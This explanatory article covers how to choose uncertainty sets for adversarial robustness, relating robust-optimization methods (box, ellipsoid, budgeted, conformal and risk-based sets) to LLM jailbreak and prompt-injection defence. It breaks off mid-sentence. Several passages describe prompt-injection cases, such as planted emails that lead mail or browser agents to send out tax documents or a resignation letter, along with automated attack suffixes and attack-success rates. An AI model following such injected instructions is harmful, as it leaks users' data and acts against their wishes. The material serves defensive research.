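# Choosing the Uncertainty Set for Adversarial Robustness in AI Alignment

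## What is being chosen when a robustness target is set for an AI system?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep behaving acceptably when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. The subject developed around image recognition, after researchers found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misread a picture. Much of the concern has since shifted to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, where an attacker writes text instead of altering pixels. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while working for someone else.

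A claim that a system is robust means little until somebody says which inputs it covers. In robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics that began to grow quickly in the late 1990s, this collection of inputs is called the uncertainty set. Machine-learning papers mostly call it the perturbation set. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) explains that the decision-maker writes down a set of values that the unknown quantities might take, without assigning probabilities to them, then looks for a solution that works for every value in the set. Its first example is an investor who splits money between risky assets and cash, and who insists on not losing money for any combination of returns in the set. As a rough rule, a bigger set lowers both the return the investor can expect and the chance of a loss. Something similar holds when the solution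 is an AI model and the unknown quantity is what people will type into it.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

Developers ordinarily train a model to do well on average. Write θ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), x for an input, and L(θ, x) for the loss, a score that goes up as the model's behaviour on x gets worse. If inputs arrive with the frequencies of some distribution D, ordinary training looks for

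$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta,x)\,]$$

where E stands for the average. A robustness target puts a maximum in its place:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{x\in U}\ L(\theta,x)$$

Here U is the uncertainty set. The inner part of the formula selects the input in U on which a given model does worst, and the outer part selects the model whose worst input is least bad. This nesting lets the adversary choose x after the developer has fixed θ, and with full knowledge of it. D no longer appears, so an input that would occur once in a billion messages counts as much as one that occurs every day.

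Suppose the loss is 1 when the output is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the failure rate. The maximum loss is 1 if U contains any input that makes the model fail, and 0 otherwise. People call a maximum of 0 a worst-case guarantee.

Machine learning adopted a mixture of the two. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, train image classifiers on

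$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

where y is the correct label, δ is the change an attacker makes to the picture x, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. In their experiments S is a norm ball, meaning every change up to a fixed size under some measure of distance. The formula takes the worst case around each example but still averages over the examples. A low value therefore leaves room for a rare example with a disaster close by. That seems tolerable for reading handwritten digits, and much less so for an assistant with access to confidential files.

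The gap between the average and the worst case can be large in current systems. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. When Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned before answering, only 0.3% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios. The first figure describes the typical attempt, so a developer who cares whether a patient attacker gets through will use the second.

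Even the second number understates the worst case, since it reflects only what one attacker found. When the testers trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, it succeeded against the same model in 36 of the same 40 scenarios. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a certificate, a mathematical proof that nothing in the set causes more than a given loss, gives an upper bound. Computing the exact value is NP-hard in most practical cases, so no one knows a general method that stays fast as the problem grows.

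### One mail assistant, four sets

An office assistant might read incoming mail, draft replies and attach files, but must never forward the payroll file. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical, in which a browser agent summarising unread mail finds an email telling it to send the user's tax documents to an attacker. OpenAI's automated attacker also discovered an attack in which the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent, following a planted email, sent the chief executive a resignation letter. Outside the laboratories, the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

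One option for this assistant is to let U contain every version of a hostile message that differs by a few characters from one the assistant already ignores, such as a plain request to send the payroll file to an outside address. A cap on the total amount of change makes this a budgeted set. The set is too big to test one message at a time. With 95 printable characters to choose from, a message of 1,000 characters has about 140 trillion versions that differ in at most three places.

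A second option is the set of all paraphrases of the message. This set excludes some small edits that the first allows, since changing "do not forward the file" to "do now forward the file" takes one letter but reverses the meaning. It also includes much larger changes, such as a translation into Portuguese, which replaces nearly every character but keeps the meaning. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may refuse a complex, optimised attack string yet comply with the same request in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

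Both of these sets need a starting message, so they cover only messages close to ones that somebody thought to write down. In the third option, U needs no starting message and is anything an outsider could send in 1,000 attempts. This is probably the closest to what the office worries about, but it is hard to define. A single successful message is enough to cause the failure, so the limit on attempts does nothing against an adversary who already knows the assistant's weak spot. It limits only someone who has to search for one. How far the search gets depends on what that person knows and whether they can see how the assistant reacts, so the set has to be based on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

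The last option for U is the set of all possible strings. There are about 10 to the power of 1,978 strings of 1,000 characters. A guarantee over this set would also cover the other three, and no one would have to predict what attackers will do. But the set also includes a legitimate request from the head of payroll for the assistant to send the file to the company's accountants. The choice of U doesn't determine whether refusing that request counts as a success or a fault.

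### The failure specification

A robustness target also needs a failure specification, the rule that defines which outputs are unacceptable. "Never forward the payroll file" and "never forward the payroll file on an outsider's instructions" require different behavior from an assistant, even when the uncertainty set for both is all strings. Under the second rule, an assistant that refuses to forward the file for the head of payroll is over-refusing, which means declining a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one.

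Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, separated defining bad output from preventing it by making the definition trivial. An output is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple", and the defender must ensure that no prompt produces one. The specification is about as narrow as possible, but it has to hold over about as wide a set of prompts as possible. *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* (2025) describes a less extreme case, searching for a small change to a model's weights that keeps a listed group of harmful tokens (words or pieces of words) improbable under the worst prompt in the whole prompt space. The paper notes that someone has to draw up the list, and that preparing for worst-case prompts may make the approach more conservative.

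The opposite arrangement is a narrow uncertainty set with a wide specification. For example, an image classifier may be required to keep the right label under tiny pixel changes, with any wrong label counting as a failure. For the mail assistant, the target might be that a few typing errors in a message never lead it to do anything its user would object to. An assistant could meet this target and still hand over the payroll file to someone writing in Portuguese, while one that protects the payroll file against every possible string could still give the customer contracts to anyone who asks. Neither target implies the other, so "more robust" is not a useful way to compare them.

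The specification also limits which sets make sense. In classification, as Hu and colleagues explain, the requirement is label invariance, which means the answer should stay the same when the input changes. That requirement breaks down if the set is too wide, because an attacker who may change every pixel can replace a cat with a dog, and "cat" is then no longer the right answer. For jailbreaks, the requirement is output safety, which means the model should not produce harmful content whatever the prompt. This set can include every string without contradiction, which is one reason guarantees over all inputs come up much more naturally for language models than for image classifiers.

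Software can check a narrow specification, which is a large practical advantage. Kim and colleagues point out that a filter that rejects any output containing "purple" solves their problem for every prompt without making the model itself more robust. The office could likewise set its mail server to block the payroll file as an attachment. But an attacker could then ask the assistant to type the salaries into the body of a reply, which does the same harm without breaking any rule about forwarding a file. In their terms, the attacker exploits the difference between the written definition and the true one.

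Closing that gap means widening the specification to something like "never disclose pay information", and then the simple check no longer works. Schwinn and colleagues point out that when the specification is as broad as "harmful", human raters disagree, some responses fall in a grey area between refusing and complying, and the automated judges are themselves language models that make mistakes. They propose that researchers work on narrower targets, such as explicit instructions to use slurs. This makes robustness easier to measure, but they acknowledge that researchers could make progress on the simplified task while deployed systems stay open to attack.

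### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most direct way to pursue a min-max target. It alternates between the two halves of the formula. With the model held fixed, the developer attacks it by searching the set for the input that produces the highest loss. The developer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that input, as in ordinary training, and repeats the search on the updated model. Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent, which calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, shifts the image slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and moves it back into the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside. For agents, another language model can do the search. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train one to write prompt injections, let it test each against a simulation of the browser agent, and then trained the agent on attacks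 of the kind that had worked.

A robustness result is only as good as the search for attacks behind it. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models to avoid the word "purple", and all three did so on every ordinary test question. When the researchers added suffixes found by an automated search, which look like gibberish, the defence held in at most 3.5% of cases. They then trained the models on ten such suffixes, and the models resisted 100% of a fresh batch found by searching against their earlier versions. When the researchers ran the search again on the newly trained models, the defence held in 8.7%, 0% and 7.7% of cases. The models are old and small by now, and the attacker did have to work harder (on one of them the suffix grew from 100 tokens to 300). But the 100% applied only to suffixes found against the earlier models, and no real attacker would have kept to those.

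Hu and colleagues identify a different weakness. Standard adversarial training searches hard around each training example but misses whatever the examples don't cover, and they think this is why requests reworded in the past tense still succeed. They use a second kind of language model to generate many new prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer, then run the local search around those too. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods achieve.

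### Where alignment comes in

A company could protect the payroll file completely by never giving the assistant access to it, which would be sensible but would show nothing about how the assistant behaves. For these targets, alignment means that the system itself chooses to behave acceptably, including when someone is trying to make it do the opposite. OpenAI, writing about prompt injection in general, describes the aim as carrying out the user's task "even when someone is actively trying to mislead them". Schwinn and colleagues use "adversarial alignment" to mean an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended training objective when its inputs are perturbed.

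A robustness figure may therefore describe the model or the whole product around it, and the two figures can differ widely. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios with the additional safeguards off, and in none with them on. Those safeguards include probes that look for injected instructions and a classifier that must approve the agent's actions. The figure with safeguards on is the relevant one for a customer, but the figure with them off is better evidence about alignment because it comes closer to measuring what the model does when nothing else is there to stop it.

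Besides inputs, U can contain a model's internal activations, data distributions or reward functions. Hu and colleagues perturb the numerical representations of words inside the model, and they limit the number of search steps instead of the distance. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang and Birrell (2026) minimise the worst adversarial loss over all distributions within a certain divergence of the training data. Bertsimas and colleagues show that an uncertain objective fits the same framework as an uncertain constraint, so a developer who is unsure what to reward could ask for a model that does acceptably under every candidate reward function.

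## How does robust optimization choose an uncertainty set, and what does the choice cost?

Robust optimization worked out most of its methods on linear programs. In a linear program, a planner chooses quantities x₁, …, xₙ (how much a plant makes of each product, say) to get the largest total value while respecting a list of limits. Each limit, or constraint, has the form

$$a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\dots+a_nx_n\le b$$

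The coefficients a are data, such as the amount of steel needed to make one unit of a product. Often the planner knows them only within intervals. If aⱼ is the best estimate, or nominal value, of coefficient j and dⱼ is its largest possible error, the true value lies between aⱼ − dⱼ and aⱼ + dⱼ. The planner has to choose x before learning the true values.

Ignoring the intervals can produce a solution that badly violates its constraints. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski give the example of PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. One constraint requires a certain sum to be at least 23.4. The usual solution makes the sum exactly 23.4 by subtracting terms that total about 104,935 from one of about 104,958. Most of the coefficients are numbers like 8.598819, which presumably come from measurements or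 forecasts. If they are off by 0.1%, the sum can fall short by 104.9, roughly 450% of the amount required. Random errors of this size break the constraint half the time, with an average shortfall of 125%.

Since only the worst combination of coefficients in the uncertainty set U matters, a robust constraint comes down to the nominal one with a safety margin:

$$\sum_j a_jx_j+\beta(x)\le b$$

The protection term β(x) is the most that errors within U can add to the left-hand side. Choosing an uncertainty set for a constraint therefore means choosing β. A larger β uses up more of b, which leaves less room for the quantities the planner wants to increase.

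### Soyster's box

The earliest version is by Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. Applied to interval data, his approach makes U a box, in which every coefficient may take any value in its own interval whatever the others do. The worst case is then the corner where every error is as large as possible and in the harmful direction:

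$$\beta(x)=\sum_j d_j|x_j|$$

The robust problem is another linear program of about the same size, so it is no harder to solve. No combination of values within the intervals can break the constraint. A planner who knows only the intervals can't safely use a smaller uncertainty set.

Planning for Soyster's case can sacrifice a lot of performance. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call it "extremely conservative" because it assumes every entry takes its worst possible value at once. The later book by Ben-Tal and colleagues gives an example with 199 risky assets and a bank account that pays 5%. The risky assets have expected returns from just over 5% to about 35%, but the worst possible return on each is below 5%. A planner using the box assumes the worst return on every asset and so puts all the money in the bank.

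### Ellipsoids

Research on the subject was sparse for two decades after Soyster and revived around 1997. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, laid out a general theory centred on ellipsoids, which leave out the corners of the box. Write ζⱼ for the error in coefficient j as a fraction of dⱼ. The box lets each ζⱼ range from −1 to 1 independently, whereas the ellipsoid limits the sum of their squares to Ω², where Ω is a number the planner picks. The worst errors within that limit are in proportion to dⱼ|xⱼ|, and they add

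$$\beta(x)=\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2x_j^2}$$

The ellipsoid's margin works roughly like a multiple of a standard deviation. Ben-Tal and colleagues compare it to an engineer's habit of assuming that a random quantity never exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations. If 200 coefficients can each add up to 1 unit, the box needs a margin of 200 units, while an ellipsoid with Ω = 3 needs about 42. When there are only a few coefficients, the ellipsoid can extend beyond their intervals, and the remedy is to use only the part inside the box.

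The square root turns the robust problem from a linear program into a conic quadratic program, a slightly more general type. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that known methods solve these in polynomial time, with about the same theoretical effort as a linear program of similar size. According to the book, however, they are more demanding in practice. The extra difficulty matters most when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, because solvers for such problems typically solve a long series of simpler ones.

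### The budgeted set

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, wanted a set that was less cautious than the box but kept the problem linear. Their premise is that the coefficients of a constraint are unlikely to all go wrong together, so the planner protects against a limited number of them doing so. That number is the budget Γ, anywhere from 0 to n, and it need not be whole. The adversary chooses zⱼ, the fraction of its maximum error that coefficient j suffers, and the fractions may add up to at most Γ:

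$$\beta(x,\Gamma)=\max_{z}\Big\{\sum_j d_j|x_j|\,z_j\;:\;0\le z_j\le1,\ \sum_j z_j\le\Gamma\Big\}$$

Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem, and Γ = n gives Soyster's box. In between, the adversary does the most harm by changing the coefficients with the largest dⱼ|xⱼ| first, moving each to its limit before starting on the next. If three coefficients could add up to 5, 3 and 1 units and Γ = 1.5, the adversary adds all of the 5 and half of the 3, so the constraint needs a margin of 6.5.

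The planner can't simply insert that sum, because which coefficients are largest depends on x, and x is still undecided. Writing a separate constraint for every possible selection would be hopeless, since there are more than 10³⁸ ways to pick 34 coefficients out of 200. Linear programming duality avoids this. It replaces a maximum by an equal minimum over new variables:

$$\beta(x,\Gamma)=\min_{q,\,p}\Big\{\Gamma q+\sum_j p_j\;:\;q+p_j\ge d_j|x_j|,\ q\ge0,\ p_j\ge0\Big\}$$

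One can think of q as the price of a unit of budget and pⱼ as the amount by which coefficient j's possible harm exceeds that price. In the small example q is 3 and the first p is 2, which gives 1.5 × 3 + 2 = 6.5 again. Every other permitted choice of q and p gives a total at least as large. So if a solver can find any values that satisfy

$$\sum_j a_jx_j+\Gamma q+\sum_j p_j\le b$$

the true worst case fits under the limit too. The minimum has disappeared, and what remains is linear. Each uncertain constraint costs one extra variable q, plus a variable p for each of its uncertain coefficients.

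This convenience has kept the set in use. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026), which defines the set as the overlap of two norm balls, calls it one of the most popular uncertainty sets in practice. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that for problems such as finding the shortest route when travel costs are uncertain, the robust version takes polynomial time whenever the nominal one does. But many problems with whole-number variables are hard even without uncertainty, and a budget doesn't make them easy.

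### The chance of violation

A budget below n leaves some combinations of errors uncovered. Bertsimas and Sim bound the chance that one of them breaks the constraint:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right)$$

Here n is the number of uncertain coefficients in that constraint. The bound requires the errors to be independent, to stay within their intervals, and to be symmetric, meaning that an overestimate is as likely as an underestimate of the same size. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove the same bound with symmetry replaced by the weaker condition that each error averages zero. Independence matters most because it lets errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Their total then typically grows like the square root of n, while the box's margin grows like n. The bound doesn't hold against an adversary who picks all the errors together, because the adversary has no reason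 to let them cancel.

For 200 uncertain coefficients and a violation chance of 1%, the formula gives Γ = 42.9. Bertsimas and Sim's own table has 33.9 for this case, because it relies on a tighter bound that they calculate from the binomial distribution. For large n the tighter bound is close to Γ = 1 + 2.33√n. The square root makes protection relatively cheaper as the number of coefficients grows:

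| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Γ from the simple bound | Γ from the tighter bound | Tighter Γ as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 29 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 47% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

### A knapsack and PILOT4

The "price of robustness" is the nominal performance that a planner gives up for protection. Bertsimas and Sim measured it on a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable selection from 200 items within a weight limit of 4,000. The nominal weights are between 20 and 29, and each may be wrong by up to 10%. The best selection is worth 5,592 with no protection and 5,283 with full protection, a loss of 5.5%. With protection against errors in about 37 weights at once (Γ ≈ 37), the loss is 1.54%, and the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 0.57%.

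Protecting against fewer overweight items sacrifices less value because it requires a smaller reserve. If every packed item could be 10% too heavy, the planner has to leave about 364 units of the weight limit unused. If only 37 items could be, a reserve of 107 units is enough. The planner creates the reserve by leaving out the least worthwhile items, so the larger reserve takes up 9% of the capacity but lowers the total value by only 5.5%.

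On PILOT4, the same method gained almost nothing over full protection unless Bertsimas and Sim accepted an unrealistically high chance of violation. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, so errors are less likely to cancel out, and limiting the chance of violation to 1% requires a budget of nearly half the coefficients.

The problem is worse in the constraint that Ben-Tal and colleagues single out. It has 27 uncertain coefficients, but in the usual solution only seven of them multiply a nonzero quantity. One of the seven accounts for 51% of the possible error, and the largest two together account for 74%. For 27 coefficients, keeping the chance of violation to 1% requires a budget of about 13. That is enough for an adversary to push all seven to their limits, so the budgeted margin at that solution is exactly the same as the box's. In the knapsack, the possible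 error is instead spread over some 150 packed items, each of which contributes little.

Full protection can still sacrifice little objective value in a problem like this. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, computed robust solutions for 90 NETLIB problems and found that they lose almost nothing. With data errors of 0.1%, the loss is below 1% for every problem, according to the book. PILOT4 is a concern only for a planner who finds the loss too large and hopes to reduce it with a smaller budget.

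### When a larger budget changes the solution

In the knapsack problem, the best achievable value falls gradually as the budget Γ grows. A portfolio problem that Bertsimas and Sim took from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski behaves differently. It has 150 shares, with expected returns rising from 15% for the first to 20% for the last. The uncertainty rises much faster, from about 2.4 percentage points either way to 29. With Γ = 0, the best plan puts everything into the last share. If each return is equally likely to land at either end of its range, this plan has a 50% chance of losing 9%.

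As Γ increases to about 17, the money spreads over more shares and the expected return falls. Beyond that, the portfolio contains all 150 shares, each in inverse proportion to its uncertainty, and its expected return stays at 16.8%. Only the calculated worst-case return keeps falling, by about a tenth of a percentage point for each unit of Γ.

The example's numbers imply another, much more abrupt change when the budget passes 40: all the money moves into the first share, which is also Soyster's solution. With a single share, only one return can go wrong, so an adversary gains nothing from a budget above 1, and the worst possible return is 12.7%. By the time the budget passes 40, the calculated worst case for the spread portfolio has dropped to the same figure, and it keeps falling as the budget grows.

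The new portfolio is better by the robust criterion but worse by most others. Its expected return is 15.0% instead of 16.8%. If the returns are independent and land at either end of their ranges, its standard deviation is also higher, at 2.4 percentage points instead of 1.3. The simple bound had already put the chance of falling short of the calculated return below 0.5% at Γ = 40, so the planner is giving up diversification to guard against combinations of bad luck that would almost never happen. Measuring the loss in return at a few small values of Γ would not have revealed this.

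The protection term can also understate the cost of robustness. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) calculates the price of robustness at different values of the budget Γ for organisations that buy electricity. The protection term, here the worst-case price adjustment, rises at first, peaks at an intermediate budget, and then falls because the plan relies less on the market. A small protection term at a high budget may only mean that the planner has stopped doing whatever carried the risk. Much of the cost at high budgets is forgone income from selling electricity, which the protection term doesn't include.

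### Judging a set

The usual criteria are whether the resulting problem can be solved, what the set covers, and how much caution it imposes. Tractability, the first of these, has influenced the field most. Ben-Tal and colleagues question the value of reducing a question to a problem that nobody can compute. The robust version of a linear program is tractable for any convex set (one without dents or holes) defined by computable inequalities. For more general problems, even a set as simple as a ball can make the robust version intractable.

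When no compact reformulation exists, Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, recommend an "adversarial approach". The planner solves the problem for a few scenarios, searches U for the scenario that violates the constraints most, adds it to the list, and solves again. Adversarial training uses much the same loop. In robust optimization, though, the search can find the true worst case when the constraint is linear and U is convex, so finding no violation proves that the solution satisfies the constraint for every scenario in U.

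The basic method guarantees that the constraints hold for every case inside the uncertainty set U, but it guarantees nothing outside U. A solution that is safe for errors of up to 15% may fail badly at 15.1%. One response is to make the set larger. Ben-Tal and colleagues also describe a globalized version, which allows violations outside U but limits them to a fixed multiple of the distance from U.

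The number of likely outcomes a set contains is a poor measure of how well it protects against violations. Suppose that every coefficient is always off by its full dⱼ, up or down with equal probability. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that an ellipsoid with Ω = 6 then contains none of the possible outcomes once there are more than 36 coefficients. The chance of a violation is still below one in ten million. The set works because it yields a margin of the right size, which depends on the errors being independent.

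The method also ignores links between constraints. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with two uncertain coefficients, in separate constraints, that always add up to 2. Every possible version of the problem has a solution, but the robust problem has none. The decision x has to be fixed in advance and must satisfy each constraint when its own coefficient is low, even though the two coefficients can't both be low at once.

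Conservatism is the easiest of the three to measure. In the example with 199 risky assets, the box guarantees a 5% profit. If the planner accepts a 0.5% risk of missing the target, the ellipsoid (cut off where it leaves the box) gives 12.0% and the budgeted set 10.1%. The budgeted set does worse because it contains the truncated ellipsoid when the simple bound is used to set both for the same risk. Both sets are too cautious. In a simulation where every return landed at one end of its range, the ellipsoid's portfolio missed its target about a tenth as often as allowed, and the budgeted set's about a fiftieth as often. When Ben-Tal and colleagues shrank the sets until the simulated risk was just under 0.5%, the profits rose to 14.7% and 13.95%. How to fit a budgeted set to data in a more principled way is still largely an open question.

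Whether caution is wasted depends on how far the planner trusts the data. Bertsimas and colleagues compared several methods on ten assets with 300 months of returns. On the original data, the budgeted set was generally the most conservative of the three robust methods. The exact probabilistic calculation did best, but solving its eight problems took 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust problems took less than ten minutes. When they randomly altered each return by up to 2%, the exact calculation did worse than at least one robust method in every case. The budgeted set's results hardly changed, even with alterations of up to 5%.

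## Can a smaller set be justified by probability?

Bertsimas and Sim can justify a budget as small as 33.9 for 200 uncertain coefficients only if the errors are independent. Planners often have no reason to believe the errors are independent, but they do have records of past outcomes. Several methods use such records to build an uncertainty set or choose its size.

### Sets fitted to past observations

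The most direct approach is to use the list of past observations as the uncertainty set. A planner with recorded travel times, for example, could choose the route whose longest recorded time is shortest. But using a list makes nearly every combinatorial problem NP-hard, including ones that are easy without uncertainty. A budgeted set keeps those problems easy, so Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng replace the list with one in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* and bound how much worse the resulting solution can be.

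Call the list U and the budgeted set U′. The number α is the smallest factor that makes the recorded costs, or weighted averages of them, at least as high in every component as anything in U′. It measures how far the budgeted set exaggerates. The number β is the smallest factor that makes the budgeted set match or exceed every record, so it measures how far the set falls short. Let x′ be the best solution for U′ and x* the best for U. If costs and quantities are never negative,

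$$\max_{c\in U}c^\top x'\;\le\;\beta\max_{c\in U'}c^\top x'\;\le\;\beta\max_{c\in U'}c^\top x^*\;\le\;\alpha\beta\max_{c\in U}c^\top x^*$$

The middle step holds because no solution has a lower worst-case cost on U′ than x′. In the paper's example, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so αβ ≈ 1.56. The worst recorded cost of the planner's solution is then at most 56% above the lowest any solution could achieve. The factor doesn't depend on which problem the planner is solving, so the same set can be used for many problems that share the same costs.

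A simple recipe takes the lowest and highest recorded value of each cost, then the smallest Γ for which the set contains every record. With three costs and two records, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the recipe gives Γ = 2. The resulting set also contains (1, 0, 1), which was never recorded, and its guarantee is a factor of 2. A set that starts from (½, ½, 0), lets each cost rise by up to 1 and has a budget of 1 lowers the factor to 1.5. Finding the best set is hard in general, since even computing α is NP-hard, and Fairbrother and colleagues tried their exact method only on problems with three costs and up to 40 records. The simple recipe was fast and still did well. In 500 random tests, many of its solutions were optimal for the recorded data even though the guarantee was above 1, so a figure like 1.56 is an upper bound, and probably a loose one.

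Other methods fit the data more closely, for instance with a union of several small sets, one around each cluster of observations. But when uncertainty unfolds over time, the possible combinations of sets multiply with each step. In *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets*, Li, Yorke-Smith and Keviczky (2025) consider a building's climate control system that plans 12 hours ahead in half-hour steps. With three sets per step, finding the worst case would mean searching 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, combinations. They avoid listing the combinations by writing the whole union as one optimization problem with yes-or-no variables.

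Unlike the approaches above, a conformal set gives the probability that tomorrow's values will fall inside it. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) describes two versions. In the one that takes less computation, the planner fits a prediction model to part of the data and measures its errors on the rest. If the rest is 99 observations, the planner ranks the 99 errors from smallest to largest and draws an ellipsoid that reaches as far as the 95th. If the next observation is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls inside the ellipsoid with a probability of at least 95%. The argument doesn't require normally distributed data or a large sample.

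A decision that is safe for the whole ellipsoid is then safe for the next observation at least 95% of the time, and often much more, since an observation outside the set may still satisfy the constraint. But this guarantee requires exchangeability. Someone who knows the ellipsoid and chooses the next value can put it outside every time.

### Sets derived from attitudes to risk

*On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) describes a common criticism of robust optimization, that the choice of uncertainty set is arbitrary and lacks a theoretical foundation. Bertsimas and Brown answered this criticism by starting from the planner's attitude to risk. The planner specifies a coherent risk measure, which determines the shape of the set, as Bertsimas and colleagues explain in their survey.

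A risk measure assigns a single number to an uncertain loss. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) lists the four properties a coherent risk measure must have. If one loss is at least as large as another in every case, its risk must be at least as high (monotonicity). Adding a fixed amount to a loss must add the same amount to its risk (translation invariance). The risk of a mixture of two losses can't exceed the same mixture of their separate risks (convexity), and doubling a loss must double its risk (positive homogeneity). The best-known coherent risk measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst share ρ of cases.

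For CVaR the derived set is easy to write down. With N equally likely past observations a₁, …, a_N of the coefficients, it is

$$U=\Big\{\sum_i q_ia_i\;:\;\sum_i q_i=1,\;\;0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\rho N}\Big\}$$

Here the adversary reweights past observations, with a cap on the weight of any single one. With 100 observations and ρ = 5%, the cap is one fifth, so the adversary does the most harm by spreading the weight equally over the five worst. If ρ is lowered to 1%, the adversary can put all the weight on the single worst observation. At 100%, every observation must have equal weight, which gives the ordinary average. The set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, so the robust version of a linear program is still a linear program.

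This gives a reason for the size of the set, which neither the box nor the ellipsoid does by itself. The planner still has to choose ρ, and the set contains only mixtures of what is in the records, so it leaves out any attack that nobody has tried yet.

Distributionally robust optimization addresses some of that worry by doubting the records themselves. It replaces the uncertainty set with an ambiguity set 𝒫, a collection of probability distributions, and looks for

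$$\min_x\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_{u\sim P}\,[L(x,u)]$$

Li and colleagues describe this as optimizing the worst-case expected performance. In moment-based versions, 𝒫 contains every distribution whose mean and spread are close to the estimates. In Wasserstein versions, it contains every distribution reachable from the recorded data by moving a limited amount of probability a limited distance. Both can take a lot of computation to solve, especially the Wasserstein version when there are many samples. Zhang and Birrell's adversarial training of language models belongs to this family.

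If 𝒫 contains, for every point in U, the distribution that puts all its weight there, the problem becomes the worst case over U again. With a smaller 𝒫, failures are still averaged over inputs, which can hide rare attacks. Suppose one in a thousand messages to the mail assistant is hostile, and the ambiguity set allows for up to one in a hundred. An assistant that gives in to every hostile message would have a worst expected failure rate of 1%, which may look tolerable even though every attacker gets the payroll file.

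### Fixing the price first

All these methods choose a set and then find out what it costs. Berthold, Heller and Seidel (2022), in *The Concept of Inverse Robustness*, reverse the order. The planner first solves the problem for the nominal scenario ū, which gives the lowest possible cost f*, and decides how much extra cost ε is acceptable. The planner then searches for a decision x and a set of scenarios W together:

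$$\max_{x,\,W}\;V(W)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,u)\le f^*+\epsilon\;\text{ and }\;g(x,u)\le0\;\text{ for all }u\in W,\quad \bar u\in W$$

The function g expresses the constraints, and the merit function V measures how much a set is worth covering. V might be the volume of W or its probability. Unlike an ordinary robust problem, this one always has a solution in some form, because a planner with no money to spare can still cover the nominal scenario alone.

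In Bertsimas and Sim's knapsack problem, a planner willing to give up 1.54% of the value would be protected against about 37 overweight items. Starting from an acceptable loss suits organisations that know what loss they can accept better than they know the risks. It would also suit a developer who has decided, say, how many extra refusals users will put up with. Berthold and colleagues allow W to take almost any shape, but they warn that a bad choice of V or of the allowed shapes can leave the problem ill-posed.

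Neither volume nor probability is a suitable V for security, because both count a small uncovered region as a small loss. An attacker who can find that region can exploit it however small it is, so the search could return a set that covers 99.9% of all inputs without stopping such an attacker. V would have to reward covering the inputs that attackers can find, and a record of ordinary use doesn't identify those inputs.

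### Robustness to most perturbations

Machine learning has its own version of the smaller set. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that adversarial training pays too much to guard against a few rare perturbations. They keep the norm ball around each example but put a probability distribution r on it, for instance one that makes every point equally likely. A classifier h then fails on an example only if it mislabels more than a share ρ of the perturbations:

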